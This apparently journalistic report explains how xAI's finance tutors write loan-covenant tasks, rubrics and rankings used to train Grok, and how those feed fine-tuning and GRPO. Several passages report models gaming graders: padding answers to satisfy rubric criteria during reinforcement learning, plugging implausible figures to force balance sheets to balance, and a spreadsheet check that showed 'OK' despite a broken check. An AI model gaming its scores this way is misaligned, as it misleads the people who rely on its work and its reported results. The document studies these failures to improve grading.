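Tutors can often preserve what is instructive about a deal while replacing the facts. In a hypothetical case, a tutor who worked in lending remembers a loan to a chain of dental clinics. The borrower paid only part of its interest in cash, and the rest was added to the debt each year. At the end of year three, the covenant limit on debt relative to earnings became much tighter. An inexperienced analyst would compare the new limit with the original loan and forget that the debt had grown. The tutor can write a problem that tests for the same mistake, using a different company and different numbers.

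| | Remembered deal | Task for Grok |
|---|---:|---:|
| Borrower | Dental clinics | Packaging maker |
| Original loan | $240m | $130m |
| Annual earnings at the start | $40m | $26m |
| Interest added to the debt each year | 4% | 5% |
| Debt after three years | $270.0m | $150.5m |
| Limit on debt relative to earnings | 5.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Annual earnings growth needed, ignoring the added interest | 2.9% | 3.6% |
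| Annual earnings growth actually needed | 7.1% | 8.8% |

For the packaging maker, the debt after three years is $130 million × 1.05³, or about $150.5 million. Dividing by 4.5 gives about $33.4 million, the earnings the company needs to stay within the limit. To reach that, it must increase its earnings by almost 9% a year, not by the 3.6% from the careless calculation. Grok can learn to avoid the mistake without seeing the dental company's figures.

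If the tutor had changed only the name and kept the loan size, dates and exact ratios, someone who worked on the original deal might recognise it. It is also safer to build a new spreadsheet than to edit an old one, which may contain hidden sheets, comments or its author's name. Some deals are too distinctive to disguise. If only one satellite operator has ever restructured its debt in a certain way, a task describing that restructuring identifies the client even without naming it. In such cases, the tutor should use public court papers or choose another deal.

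### Ownership and recordings

In its risk posting, xAI told applicants that it owns everything tutors produce and treats it as "work-for-hire". Under American copyright law, the employer counts as the author of such work from the start, so a tutor could not sell the same worked example to OpenAI or publish it in a textbook without xAI's permission.

The rule is more complicated for the contractors xAI began seeking by March. A contractor's output is work made for hire only if there is a written agreement and the work falls into one of nine categories. These include compilations, tests and answer material for tests, which might well cover many training tasks. Companies often add a clause transferring any remaining rights. In either case, xAI can acquire only the rights the tutor is entitled to give. If a banker copies a former employer's template, xAI's terms do not remove the bank's rights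 in it.

xAI's claim covered more than written work. Tutors might have to record audio explanations of risk models or reason through scenarios on video, and xAI called these tasks essential to the job. The recordings could be valuable because people often explain aloud a judgement that they would leave out of a spreadsheet. But a voice or a face is harder to disguise than a set of accounts. xAI did not state in the posting how long it would keep the recordings, or whether it might use a tutor's voice for anything else.

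### Training on SpaceX's own staff

By August, Musk planned to draw on a much larger group of employees. At a company meeting that SpaceX posted on X, he said the company would train Grok on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including the work of its staff. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported that SpaceX had not explained which information it would include or how it would handle employees' data. Musk presented the plan partly as a way to give Grok good values. He called the staff "some of the very best humans on Earth", according to The Next Web's *Musk says SpaceX AI will out-earn rockets by September*, and told them they would "effectively be the parents of the AI".

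AI developers want records of people doing real work on computers to train agents, and the newsletter Tech Brew noted that a company's own employees are a cheap source of them. SpaceX presumably has budgets, supplier contracts and cash forecasts that would be useful for teaching Grok corporate finance, though they all come from one very unusual company.

Some of the documents could also contain inside information. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, so its unpublished results could move its share price. If Musk meant "sum total" literally, the company would have to keep those results out of any version of Grok that outsiders can use.

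Employees had other reasons to want details. It was unclear whether they could refuse, and SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment. Meta had begun recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens in April. About 1,600 of them signed a petition against the programme, Hong reported, and Meta paused it in June after private conversations and performance data became visible across the company.

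xAI had recently had a data problem of its own. In July it deleted customer data after Grok Build, its coding tool, uploaded sensitive information. In one test the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). It was unclear how many customers the uploads affected or whether anyone had looked at the data. Another concern came to light in October, in The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Cursor is a coding company that SpaceX was then acquiring. An investigation does not establish that any data was misused, but both episodes suggest that a promise to keep financial records separate would have needed outside checks.

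### Buying the records of failed startups

In September, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had discussed buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups to train its models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, wrote that the talks were informal and might not lead to a deal, and that SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. 杨, in *SpaceX考虑从倒闭初创公司购买数据，为Grok AI模型扩充训练资源*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, noted that the in-house finance tutors were still helping to improve Grok in finance.

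A failed startup's files might be quite useful to a lender, because they could include a forecast, the loan that depended on it and a record of how the forecast went wrong. But a collection of only failures would be misleading, so Grok would also need files from companies that borrowed heavily and survived. It is also unclear whether SpaceX wanted financial papers at all.

Google's purchase of records from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May, gives some idea of the price and the likely objections. Google offered $10 million for an archive with about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. At xAI's top rate of $100 an hour, the same money would pay for 100,000 hours of tutoring, or about 48 full-time experts for a year. The archive is far larger than anything those experts could write, but nobody has marked which of the decisions in it were sensible.

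Spirit left passenger information out of the sale, but the material included employees' tax forms, employment contracts and litigation files, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Seeking Customer Data From Dead Startups to Train AI* (Yildirim, 2026). The flight attendants' union objected that removing names would not be enough, since the data could still reveal which employees had been investigated and what colleagues had said about management.

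The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, after Google agreed to exclude medical, disciplinary and identity records, make no attempt to reidentify anyone, and let an independent assessor review the data. A judge approved the sale eight days later (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, still worried that somebody would eventually link the data to individuals if it were copied, licensed or stolen.

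SpaceX's idea raises a harder problem because it involved customers' records. Customers gave a startup their information to use its product, and many would not expect it to end up in Grok. Constantin argued that in Europe the startup may have had no right to sell it. Ireland's data protection regulator has been investigating since April 2025 whether Grok's training on Europeans' public posts was lawful. Spirit's employees had a union to bargain for them, but a failed startup's customers would probably have nobody to do the same and might not find out about the sale until it was over.

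## Writing and grading a financial modelling task

Once a tutor has suitable documents, the tutor turns them into a problem with an answer that someone can check. None of the finance tasks that xAI's tutors wrote appears to be public.

Several research groups, however, have described how they produced similar tasks, and the steps are fairly standard. An expert chooses a decision that comes up at work, supplies the figures, states the assumptions, solves the problem and writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer). A second expert then checks everything. The loan task below was invented to illustrate these steps and is not one of xAI's.

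### A loan with a debt limit

Suppose a fund has lent money to a manufacturer whose sales are weakening. Whether the fund should open talks with the company now depends on how likely the company is to break its loan covenant at the end of the year. That question is a better starting point for a task than "build a debt model" because it gives the calculation a purpose and makes some mistakes more serious than others.

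The company starts the year with $500 million of debt at 9% interest. The fund expects it to earn $100 million of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which lenders use as a rough guide to the cash a business produces before it pays lenders and taxes. Depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, is $20 million. Capital spending, the cash spent on new equipment, is also $20 million. The tax rate is 25%, and the covenant limits closing debt to 6.0 times the year's EBITDA.

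The tutor also has to state the assumptions that a colleague would otherwise ask about. Here the fund charges interest on the opening balance, the company can deduct all of that interest from its taxable profit, and all spare cash goes towards repaying debt. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks, similarly gave every AI system a short file of house standards to avoid penalising a system for failing to guess a convention.

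The expert's worked answer is the reference solution. It covers the expected case and a weak case in which EBITDA falls to $80 million.

| $ million | Expected case | Weak case |
|---|---:|---:|
| EBITDA | 100.00 | 80.00 |
| Depreciation | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| Interest, 9% of opening debt | −45.00 | −45.00 |
| Taxable profit | 35.00 | 15.00 |
| Tax at 25% | −8.75 | −3.75 |
| Profit after tax | 26.25 | 11.25 |
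| Depreciation added back, as it uses no cash | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Capital spending | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| Debt repaid | 26.25 | 11.25 |
| Closing debt | 473.75 | 488.75 |
| Closing debt divided by EBITDA | 4.74 times | 6.11 times |

The company is well within its covenant limit in the expected case but breaches it in the weak case. A 20% fall in EBITDA cuts the repayment by more than half, because the interest bill stays the same.

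It is easy to miss the breach by leaving the old EBITDA in the last line. Dividing $488.75 million by $100 million gives 4.89 times, which looks healthy. Every other number is correct, and in a spreadsheet the mistake may be a single cell that still points to the expected case. Relying on that ratio, the fund would probably do nothing until the company reported its results.

The tutor has also placed the weak case close to the limit. The breach begins when EBITDA falls below about $81.3 million, so fairly small errors elsewhere in the calculation can change the conclusion.

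### Interest on the average balance

Charging interest on the opening balance keeps the arithmetic simple. Charging it on the average of the opening and closing balances is more accurate if the company repays its debt gradually through the year, but it makes the calculation circular. Interest depends on closing debt, closing debt depends on the repayment, and the repayment depends on the cash left after interest.

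Call the repayment R. The average balance is then 500 − R/2, and 9% of it is 45 − 0.045R. In the weak case, EBITDA less depreciation is $60 million. Capital spending and the depreciation added back cancel out, so the repayment equals profit after tax:

R = 0.75 × (60 − 45 + 0.045R) = 11.25 + 0.03375R

Solving for R gives 11.25/0.96625, or about $11.64 million. Closing debt is $488.36 million, or 6.10 times EBITDA, which is still a breach.

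A spreadsheet usually reaches this answer by repeating the calculation. It starts with a repayment of $11.25 million, recalculates the interest and gets $11.63 million, then repeats the step and gets $11.64 million. Analysts often add a switch that turns the loop off, because an error can otherwise stay in the loop after someone has fixed its cause. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that human experts built these switches correctly, while the two AI models whose work the experts graded, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could not keep such loops intact.

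The same problem comes up in valuation, where the rate for converting future cash into today's money depends partly on what the company's shares are worth. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of an analyst who guesses that the shares are worth $60 million and gets a valuation of $80 million. Because the valuation doesn't match the guess it was based on, the analyst has to recalculate the rate from $80 million and repeat this until the two figures agree.

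The choice of method changes the loan repayment by only $0.39 million, but the tutor still has to specify one method or accept both. Otherwise, a grader may mark a careful answer wrong.

### Scoring the answer

A simple rubric for the weak case, with interest on the opening balance, could have ten points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Debt repaid is $11.25 million | 3 |
| Closing debt is $488.75 million | 2 |
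| Closing debt is 6.11 times EBITDA | 2 |
| The answer identifies the covenant breach | 3 |

An answer that divides by the old EBITDA gets five points, for the repayment and the closing debt. That is generous, because the fund would miss a breach if it relied on the answer.

A stricter tutor could subtract points from a response that tells the fund the borrower complies. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of finance and law questions, allows weights from −10 to 10 for this purpose. Another option is to cap the total. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets caps for eight serious failures, including circular calculations that never settle. One workbook in its tests passed 96% of its checks although its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. The cap reduced its score from 60 out of 100 to 40.

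The simple rubric gives some answers too little credit. If Grok left out tax but did everything else properly, it would report a repayment of $15 million, closing debt of $485 million and a ratio of 6.06. It would correctly identify the breach but score only three points, fewer than the answer that missed the breach, because one mistake makes three numbers wrong. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to avoid penalising the same mistake twice.

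School examiners deal with this by giving credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong number. On that basis, the answer without tax would score seven. But the tutor should not extend this credit to the conclusion. Reporting no breach follows logically from a ratio of 4.89, so an answer with that ratio would rise from five to eight if credit carried forward to the final criterion.

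| Answer | Closing debt | Ratio | Finds the breach | Simple score | With credit for later steps |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | $488.75m | 6.11 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Divides by old EBITDA | $488.75m | 4.89 | No | 5 | 5 |
| Forgets tax | $485.00m | 6.06 | Yes | 3 | 7 |
| Forgets capital spending | $468.75m | 5.86 | No | 0 | 4 |

The tutor also has to decide how close a number must be to the right figure. Even with a tolerance of 1%, closing debt of $485 million would pass despite the missing tax, because most of the debt carries over from the start of the year. It would fail with a tolerance of $0.1 million.

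Grok could also earn three points by guessing that there is a breach. The tutor can discourage this by writing a second version with EBITDA of $85 million, in which the ratio is 5.71 and the borrower complies.

### The second expert

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how bankers review each other's tasks. A banker recreates a request from a previous job, completes it with the tools that the AI will have, and explains each step. An AI model attempts the same task, and the banker compares the two results before writing the rubric. A second banker then edits everything, and they exchange drafts until both are satisfied. Finally, two more bankers vote on the task, and either can send it back.

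Comparing the two pieces of work helps the author notice mistakes that a banker would not expect. It could also produce a rubric that fits one AI model's habits too closely, which the reviewers had to watch for.

The 172 bankers worked more than 5,700 hours to produce 100 finished tasks, or about 57 hours each, including time on abandoned drafts. At xAI's hourly rates, a task would cost roughly $2,600 to $5,700. These tasks were much bigger than the loan example. Bankers took an average of five hours to solve one, and the average rubric had 150 criteria, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical).

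The rubrics were long partly because bankers disagreed. They found very different flaws in the same work, and committees struggled to agree on criteria. Lau and colleagues eventually gave them AI-written drafts and standard templates to adapt. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, experts wrote the first version of each rubric, GPT-5.4 refined it, and at least three other experts reviewed the result.

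In the loan example, a reviewer might well question the tax line. American tax law generally limits the interest that a large company can deduct to about 30% of a figure close to EBITDA. In the weak case, the company could deduct only $24 million, not $45 million. Tax would rise to $9 million, the repayment would fall to $6 million, and the ratio would be about 6.2. If the task did not state the assumption that all interest is deductible, a tax specialist's more realistic answer would lose seven of the ten points.

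AI may be able to draft more of the grading criteria, which would save xAI's tutors some time, though xAI would still need them to solve the problems and check the assumptions. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts compared expert-written and automatically generated rubrics for 45 finance questions, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the expert's rubric on only five questions. But experts had guided the automatic system, and a rubric that analysts prefer does not necessarily produce more accurate scores.

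### Common errors in financial models

A tutor who knows which mistakes are common can write tasks that expose them. Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt in which an AI system got the final number wrong.

| Main cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying staff a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a committed credit line sat unused |
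| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the calculation wrongly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of the strongest systems' failures. This matters for xAI because ordinary software can detect a blank cell, but it takes someone with lending experience to notice that the company forgot its credit line.

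Krumdick and colleagues also saw AI models link forecasts to the wrong period, which is close to the old-EBITDA mistake. Others typed in numbers where formulas belonged. Such a spreadsheet may show the right answer, but it won't update when someone changes an assumption. In some cases the AI inserted implausible figures to make the balance sheet balance. It would have earned full marks for this under a rubric that required only that the two sides match.

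Built-in checks can fail too. In one spreadsheet by Grok 4.6, an overall warning indicator counted cells that read "FAIL" but ignored cells containing an error message, so it could show "OK" when a check had broken. Poeltl and colleagues found this kind of problem in dozens of workbooks by several AI systems.

A spreadsheet with correct numbers can still mislead its reader. When Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led it to acquire 179 more of them than it intended. This is a good reason to include some criteria on layout and labelling, although they should carry fewer points than the answer itself.

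The experts who write reference solutions also make mistakes. In *FrontierFinance*, their models generally worked, but some forecasts were simplistic. A few used short historical averages despite a visible trend. The second expert therefore needs to check the first expert's assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

### How often graders agree

Two experts using the same rubric will sometimes score the same answer differently, and how often depends largely on what they have to judge. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, most criteria concerned calculated values, tolerances and required fields, and human graders almost always agreed. The bankers in *BankerToolBench* also judged methods and presentation. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, marked research reports. In *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations, experts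 ranked whole pieces of work without a rubric.

| Study | What graders judged | Agreement between humans | Agreement between AI and humans |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *MKA* | Mostly factual criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Lau and colleagues | Bankers' criteria for files | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Criteria for financial reports | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | 71% | 66% |

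The tasks and graders differed, so the table is only a rough comparison. Raw percentages can also overstate agreement, since two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.62 between the analysts in *FinResearchBench II*.

In *PRBench*, experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria that other experts had written, but the kappa for their agreement was only 0.589 when they used the criteria to grade answers. They seem to have found it easier to agree on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contained it.

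Tax work may be no easier to grade, despite tax law's detailed rules. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law agreed completely on only three of 20 statements. Graders also differ on how much partial credit to give. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

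Graders should rarely disagree about the three numbers in the loan example, but they are more likely to disagree about the breach. If Grok writes that the covenant "looks tight", one lender might accept this as a warning and another might give it no points. The tutor could prevent this by requiring Grok to state clearly that debt exceeds the limit.

Expert grading is also slow. Each comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour, and each financial model in *FrontierFinance* took more than two and a half hours to grade. A company that wants scores for thousands of answers will therefore probably use an AI grader for most of them. The table suggests that AI graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but high overall agreement can hide missed faults. The AI grader in *MBABench-2.0* matched experts on 96.4% of criteria, yet it missed 11.1% of the faults they found.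 Most criteria were satisfied, so the missed faults had little effect on overall agreement.

A good reference solution makes an AI grader more dependable. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had AI models grade answers to Taiwanese national exam questions and measured how far differences in the scores reflected the answers rather than the choice of grader, on a scale where 1 is best. The result was 0.880 with a full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. On this evidence, xAI was right to ask its tutors for detailed solutions.

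Detailed criteria probably matter more in finance than they did in these exams, because a large spreadsheet can be correct in many different layouts. Krumdick and colleagues found that giving an AI grader the experts' rubric raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. Even with the rubric, the grader scored other AI models' work too generously.

### Answers that score well by being long

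Suppose the tutor adds five one-point criteria to the loan rubric, for mentioning refinancing, interest rates, competition, customers and management. A long memo that covers all five but misses the breach now scores 10 out of 15, the same as a short answer that gets the whole calculation right but mentions none of them.

An AI model can learn to exploit this when its developer trains it on the scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training as the model satisfied more criteria that tested for the presence of something. Criteria that tested for the absence of something had almost no relationship with length. The study did not establish that the rubrics caused the growth, but that is plausible. Longer answers also gave the model more chances to make false claims.

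Lin found less reason for concern. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but AI models that generally wrote more did not score higher as a result. However, these models had not been trained on the rubrics, so they could not have learned that extra detail would raise their scores.

One remedy is to adjust scores for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowered the scores of answers longer than the median and raised the scores of shorter ones. In lending, this adjustment could penalise an answer for showing its working. In the loan example, it would be better to drop the five extra criteria or subtract points for false statements about the covenant.

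### Questions with no single answer

The loan has one correct answer because the tutor fixed every assumption. Real lenders have to choose their own assumptions, and competent people choose differently. Lu and colleagues tested this by grading professional valuations of the same company against each other. In 108 comparisons, the median score was 0.33 out of 1. Analysts agreed fairly often on the return from a safe investment, which they can look up, but only 13% of comparisons matched on the overall rate used to discount a company's future cash. The typical difference in estimated share price was 25%.

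A rubric that accepts only one expert's forecast would therefore fail many other experts. Lu and colleagues instead checked sums and accounting rules exactly, and accepted a range of values based on professional practice for some matters of judgement. Under this grading, senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, so the rubric still separated experienced analysts from beginners. But a range based on common practice will include common mistakes, and it may penalise an analyst with a good reason to depart from that practice.

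Some rubrics also require things that professionals leave out. In *FinProBench* (2026), work by human professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, only about three points more than the best AI system. Grading a few professional answers before using a rubric would help reveal such requirements. If respected lenders repeatedly lose points on the same criterion, the criterion may be at fault.

Suppose the tutor now asks whether the fund should waive the breach. With EBITDA of $80 million, the company is allowed to owe up to $480 million, and it is $8.75 million over that limit. One lender might accept a fee and wait for sales to recover, while another might ask the owners to put in enough cash to cover the excess. The rubric could give points for calculating the $8.75 million, asking whether the fall in earnings is temporary and making a recommendation that fits the evidence. It should not require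 the recommendation to match the tutor's own.

Even this captures only part of what an experienced lender knows. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu et al., 2026), from a project involving the hedge fund Bridgewater, argues that a strong investor's judgement is hard to put into words or teach. A lender may distrust a forecast because of how the borrower's managers answered a question three years ago, and a tutor would struggle to turn that into a criterion worth two points.

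## Turning experts' work into training

The method engineers use to train Grok depends on what the expert has produced, such as a worked solution or a rubric. xAI wanted its risk tutors to deliver labels, rankings, critiques and full solutions, and to help develop benchmarks. The copy of its equity research posting titled *AI Finance Tutor* also lists realistic scenarios covering work such as earnings analysis and changes to an analyst's estimates.

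| What xAI asked tutors for | How a developer can use it |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Supervised fine-tuning, or reference solutions for grading |
| Rankings of Grok's answers | Training on experts' preferences |
| Critiques | Corrected answers for fine-tuning, or new rubric criteria |
| Labels and evaluations | Scores for reinforcement learning, or a check on AI graders |
| Realistic scenarios | Tasks for reinforcement learning |
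| Benchmarks | Testing, so they have to stay out of training |

Tutors' work is used in post-training, the later and smaller part of building a chatbot. Grok gets most of its language and general knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a body of text. For Grok 4.5, that text came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). If 500 tutors each wrote 1,000 words every working day for a year, they would produce about 125 million words, far less than a hundredth of one per cent of that total. Their work can still matter because post-training concentrates on how Grok answers a particular kind of request.

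### What xAI has disclosed

xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok on finance. Its general descriptions of training used to be very thin: Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a research centre that studies large AI models, marked the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". By August 2026 xAI was confirming in its public summary that employees and tutors create training data where suitable data doesn't exist. Tutors had also used the company's own AI models to produce synthetic conversations.

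xAI trained Grok 4.6 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The reinforcement learning covered knowledge work, the category in which finance would fall. But the fine-tuning examples came largely from another AI. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company explained that it had used Grok 4.5 to regenerate them and had filtered out faulty ones with automated checks. Human experts may have written the questions, taught the older version or helped to set the rewards, but Grok 4.6 was probably not copying many bankers' answers word for word.

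The company has also put more effort into reinforcement learning. It used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. For Grok 4.7, it ran the stage for longer and on harder problems, many of which take hours, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Fine-tuning still mattered. Musk said in November that his team had extensively revised the fine-tuning data for Grok 4.8, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). None of these accounts mentions the finance tutors, so they don't show which stage used the tutors' work.

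### Imitating a worked solution

Supervised fine-tuning makes the most direct use of an expert's answer. Engineers give the AI model the tutor's question and train it to reproduce the tutor's solution one token at a time. At each step the AI model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the expert wrote. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

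loss = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(last word)]

The AI model bases each probability on the question and the expert's earlier words. Suppose the expert's answer is "The covenant is breached", and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105 + 1.609, or about 2.04. Most of the loss comes from "breached", so training has the most to correct there. If the probability of that word rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.66.

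This is a good way to teach the form of professional work, such as where a credit memo states its assumptions, the order in which an analyst builds a forecast, and which terms lenders use. But it takes a lot of expert time. Bankers averaged five hours on each of *BankerToolBench*'s tasks. At that pace, 1,000 hours would yield roughly 200 solutions, not counting the time to check them. Those hours would cost $100,000 at xAI's top pay rate.

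The main danger is that the model imitates experts without understanding their work. The training loss doesn't weight words by how much they matter to a lender. In a 400-word memo, the debt ratio and the conclusion take up only a few tokens, so a model that matches the expert's style everywhere else can have a low loss while getting both wrong.

During fine-tuning, unlike in real use, the AI model always continues from the expert's correct earlier steps. When it answers a real question, it continues from its own. If it miscalculates interest in the first year, its training may have included no example of an analyst noticing and fixing such a mistake. This gives developers one reason to want critiques as well as solutions. xAI asked its quantitative finance tutors for both. An expert's correction of a faulty Grok answer shows how to recover from the kind of error Grok makes.

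Experts can also know a subject so well that they leave out their reasoning. A lender might assume 3% growth for a packaging company because she has followed the industry for 20 years. If her solution doesn't explain the figure, fine-tuning rewards the model for producing a precise number without any basis. The audio explanations xAI wanted could help if tutors said why they chose each assumption.

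### Learning from rankings

Ranking answers usually takes less time than writing them. A tutor who puts four answers in order also supplies six comparisons, because four answers form six different pairs. Developers often use such choices to train a separate AI model, called a reward model, that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams, converts two scores into the chance that an expert will prefer answer A to answer B:

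P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The logistic function converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a tutor prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Suppose the tutor prefers A but the reward model scores it one point below B. The formula gives A a 27% chance of being preferred, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. After many corrections, engineers use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

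Rankings are a useful complement to rubrics because they can help train a model in qualities that experts recognise but struggle to define, such as whether a memo gives a risk the right amount of attention. But they can be slow to collect. At *GDPval*'s pace of more than an hour per comparison, 1,000 expert hours would produce fewer than 1,000 comparisons, although short answers take much less time.

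A ranking also doesn't show whether the better answer is good. If two memos both miss a covenant breach, the tutor still has to pick one, and the reward model is trained to score that one higher. Adding ten points to every score would not change the formula's predictions.

The more serious risk is that graders prefer polish. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to fit superficial features such as length and formatting. A tutor comparing spreadsheets in a hurry notices clear headings and a confident summary long before finding a formula that points to the wrong cell. If the tidier answer wins 70% of the comparisons, for whatever reason, a reward model could predict 70% of the choices from layout alone. Training the chatbot on those scores would then make its spreadsheets tidier without making the formulas much more accurate.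 Asking tutors to check the numbers before they rank the answers would reduce the problem, but they would lose much of the time that ranking saves.

### Reinforcement learning from rubric scores

A rubric allows the developer to score an answer against stated requirements instead of learning experts' tastes from their choices. One common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It works as follows:

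1. The AI model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A grader, usually another AI model, checks each answer against the expert's rubric. The score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's relative advantage.
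4. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.
5. The slightly changed AI model moves on to new questions.

Suppose four attempts at the loan problem score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is √0.125, or 0.354. The relative advantages are therefore 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

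The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and has no direct effect on the two in the middle. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy sentence in the best answer along with its correct arithmetic, and discourages the sound steps in the worst answer along with its mistake. Over many attempts these side effects should partly cancel out, because similar clumsy sentences will also appear in answers that score badly.

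Each answer is judged against the rest of its group. If no answer had been right and the scores were 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean would be 0.375 and each answer that scored 0.5 would have an advantage of 0.58. On the simple loan rubric, an answer can score 0.5 even if it wrongly tells the fund that the borrower has complied with its covenant, and training would make that answer more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 0.52, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.48 produce the same four advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even if the small differences come from an inconsistent grader.

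Developers limit how much one update can change an AI model. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the fund manager Vanguard gave no extra credit for raising a token's probability by more than 28% or cutting it by more than 20%. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

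### Why partial credit helps

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the AI model learns nothing from the question. This happens often when the only possible scores are right and wrong. If each answer has a probability p of being right, the chance that all G answers get the same mark is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a model answers a hard question correctly one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance of being useless for training because every answer is wrong. If the model is right one time in a hundred, the chance is about 92%. A tutor who writes extremely difficult problems may therefore contribute very little if xAI marks only the final answer.

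Partial credit still lets training distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it has to go to steps that lead towards a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning also uses expert time differently, because once someone has written the rubric, an AI grader can apply it to any number of attempts. In one of their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of about 20,000 questions, or around 320,000 answers for one pass through the data. Grading these at an hour each would occupy more than 150 experts full-time for a year. A good rubric still takes a long time to prepare. *BankerToolBench* averaged 57 hours per finished task, and at that rate 1,000 hours would produce only 17 tasks.

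### Experiments with rubric rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* is a natural starting point for judging whether this work improves AI models. Its researchers were at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small AI model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on medicine and science. For one comparison, they trained it on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and kept another 1,000 for testing.

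| Training method | Score on the test questions |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from an AI grader | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from an AI grader that also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by human experts | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics worked much better than imitation, but the test also used rubrics, which gave an AI model that had practised meeting rubric criteria an advantage over one that had practised writing like a doctor. In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so some of the gain there may have come from learning what that grader accepts.

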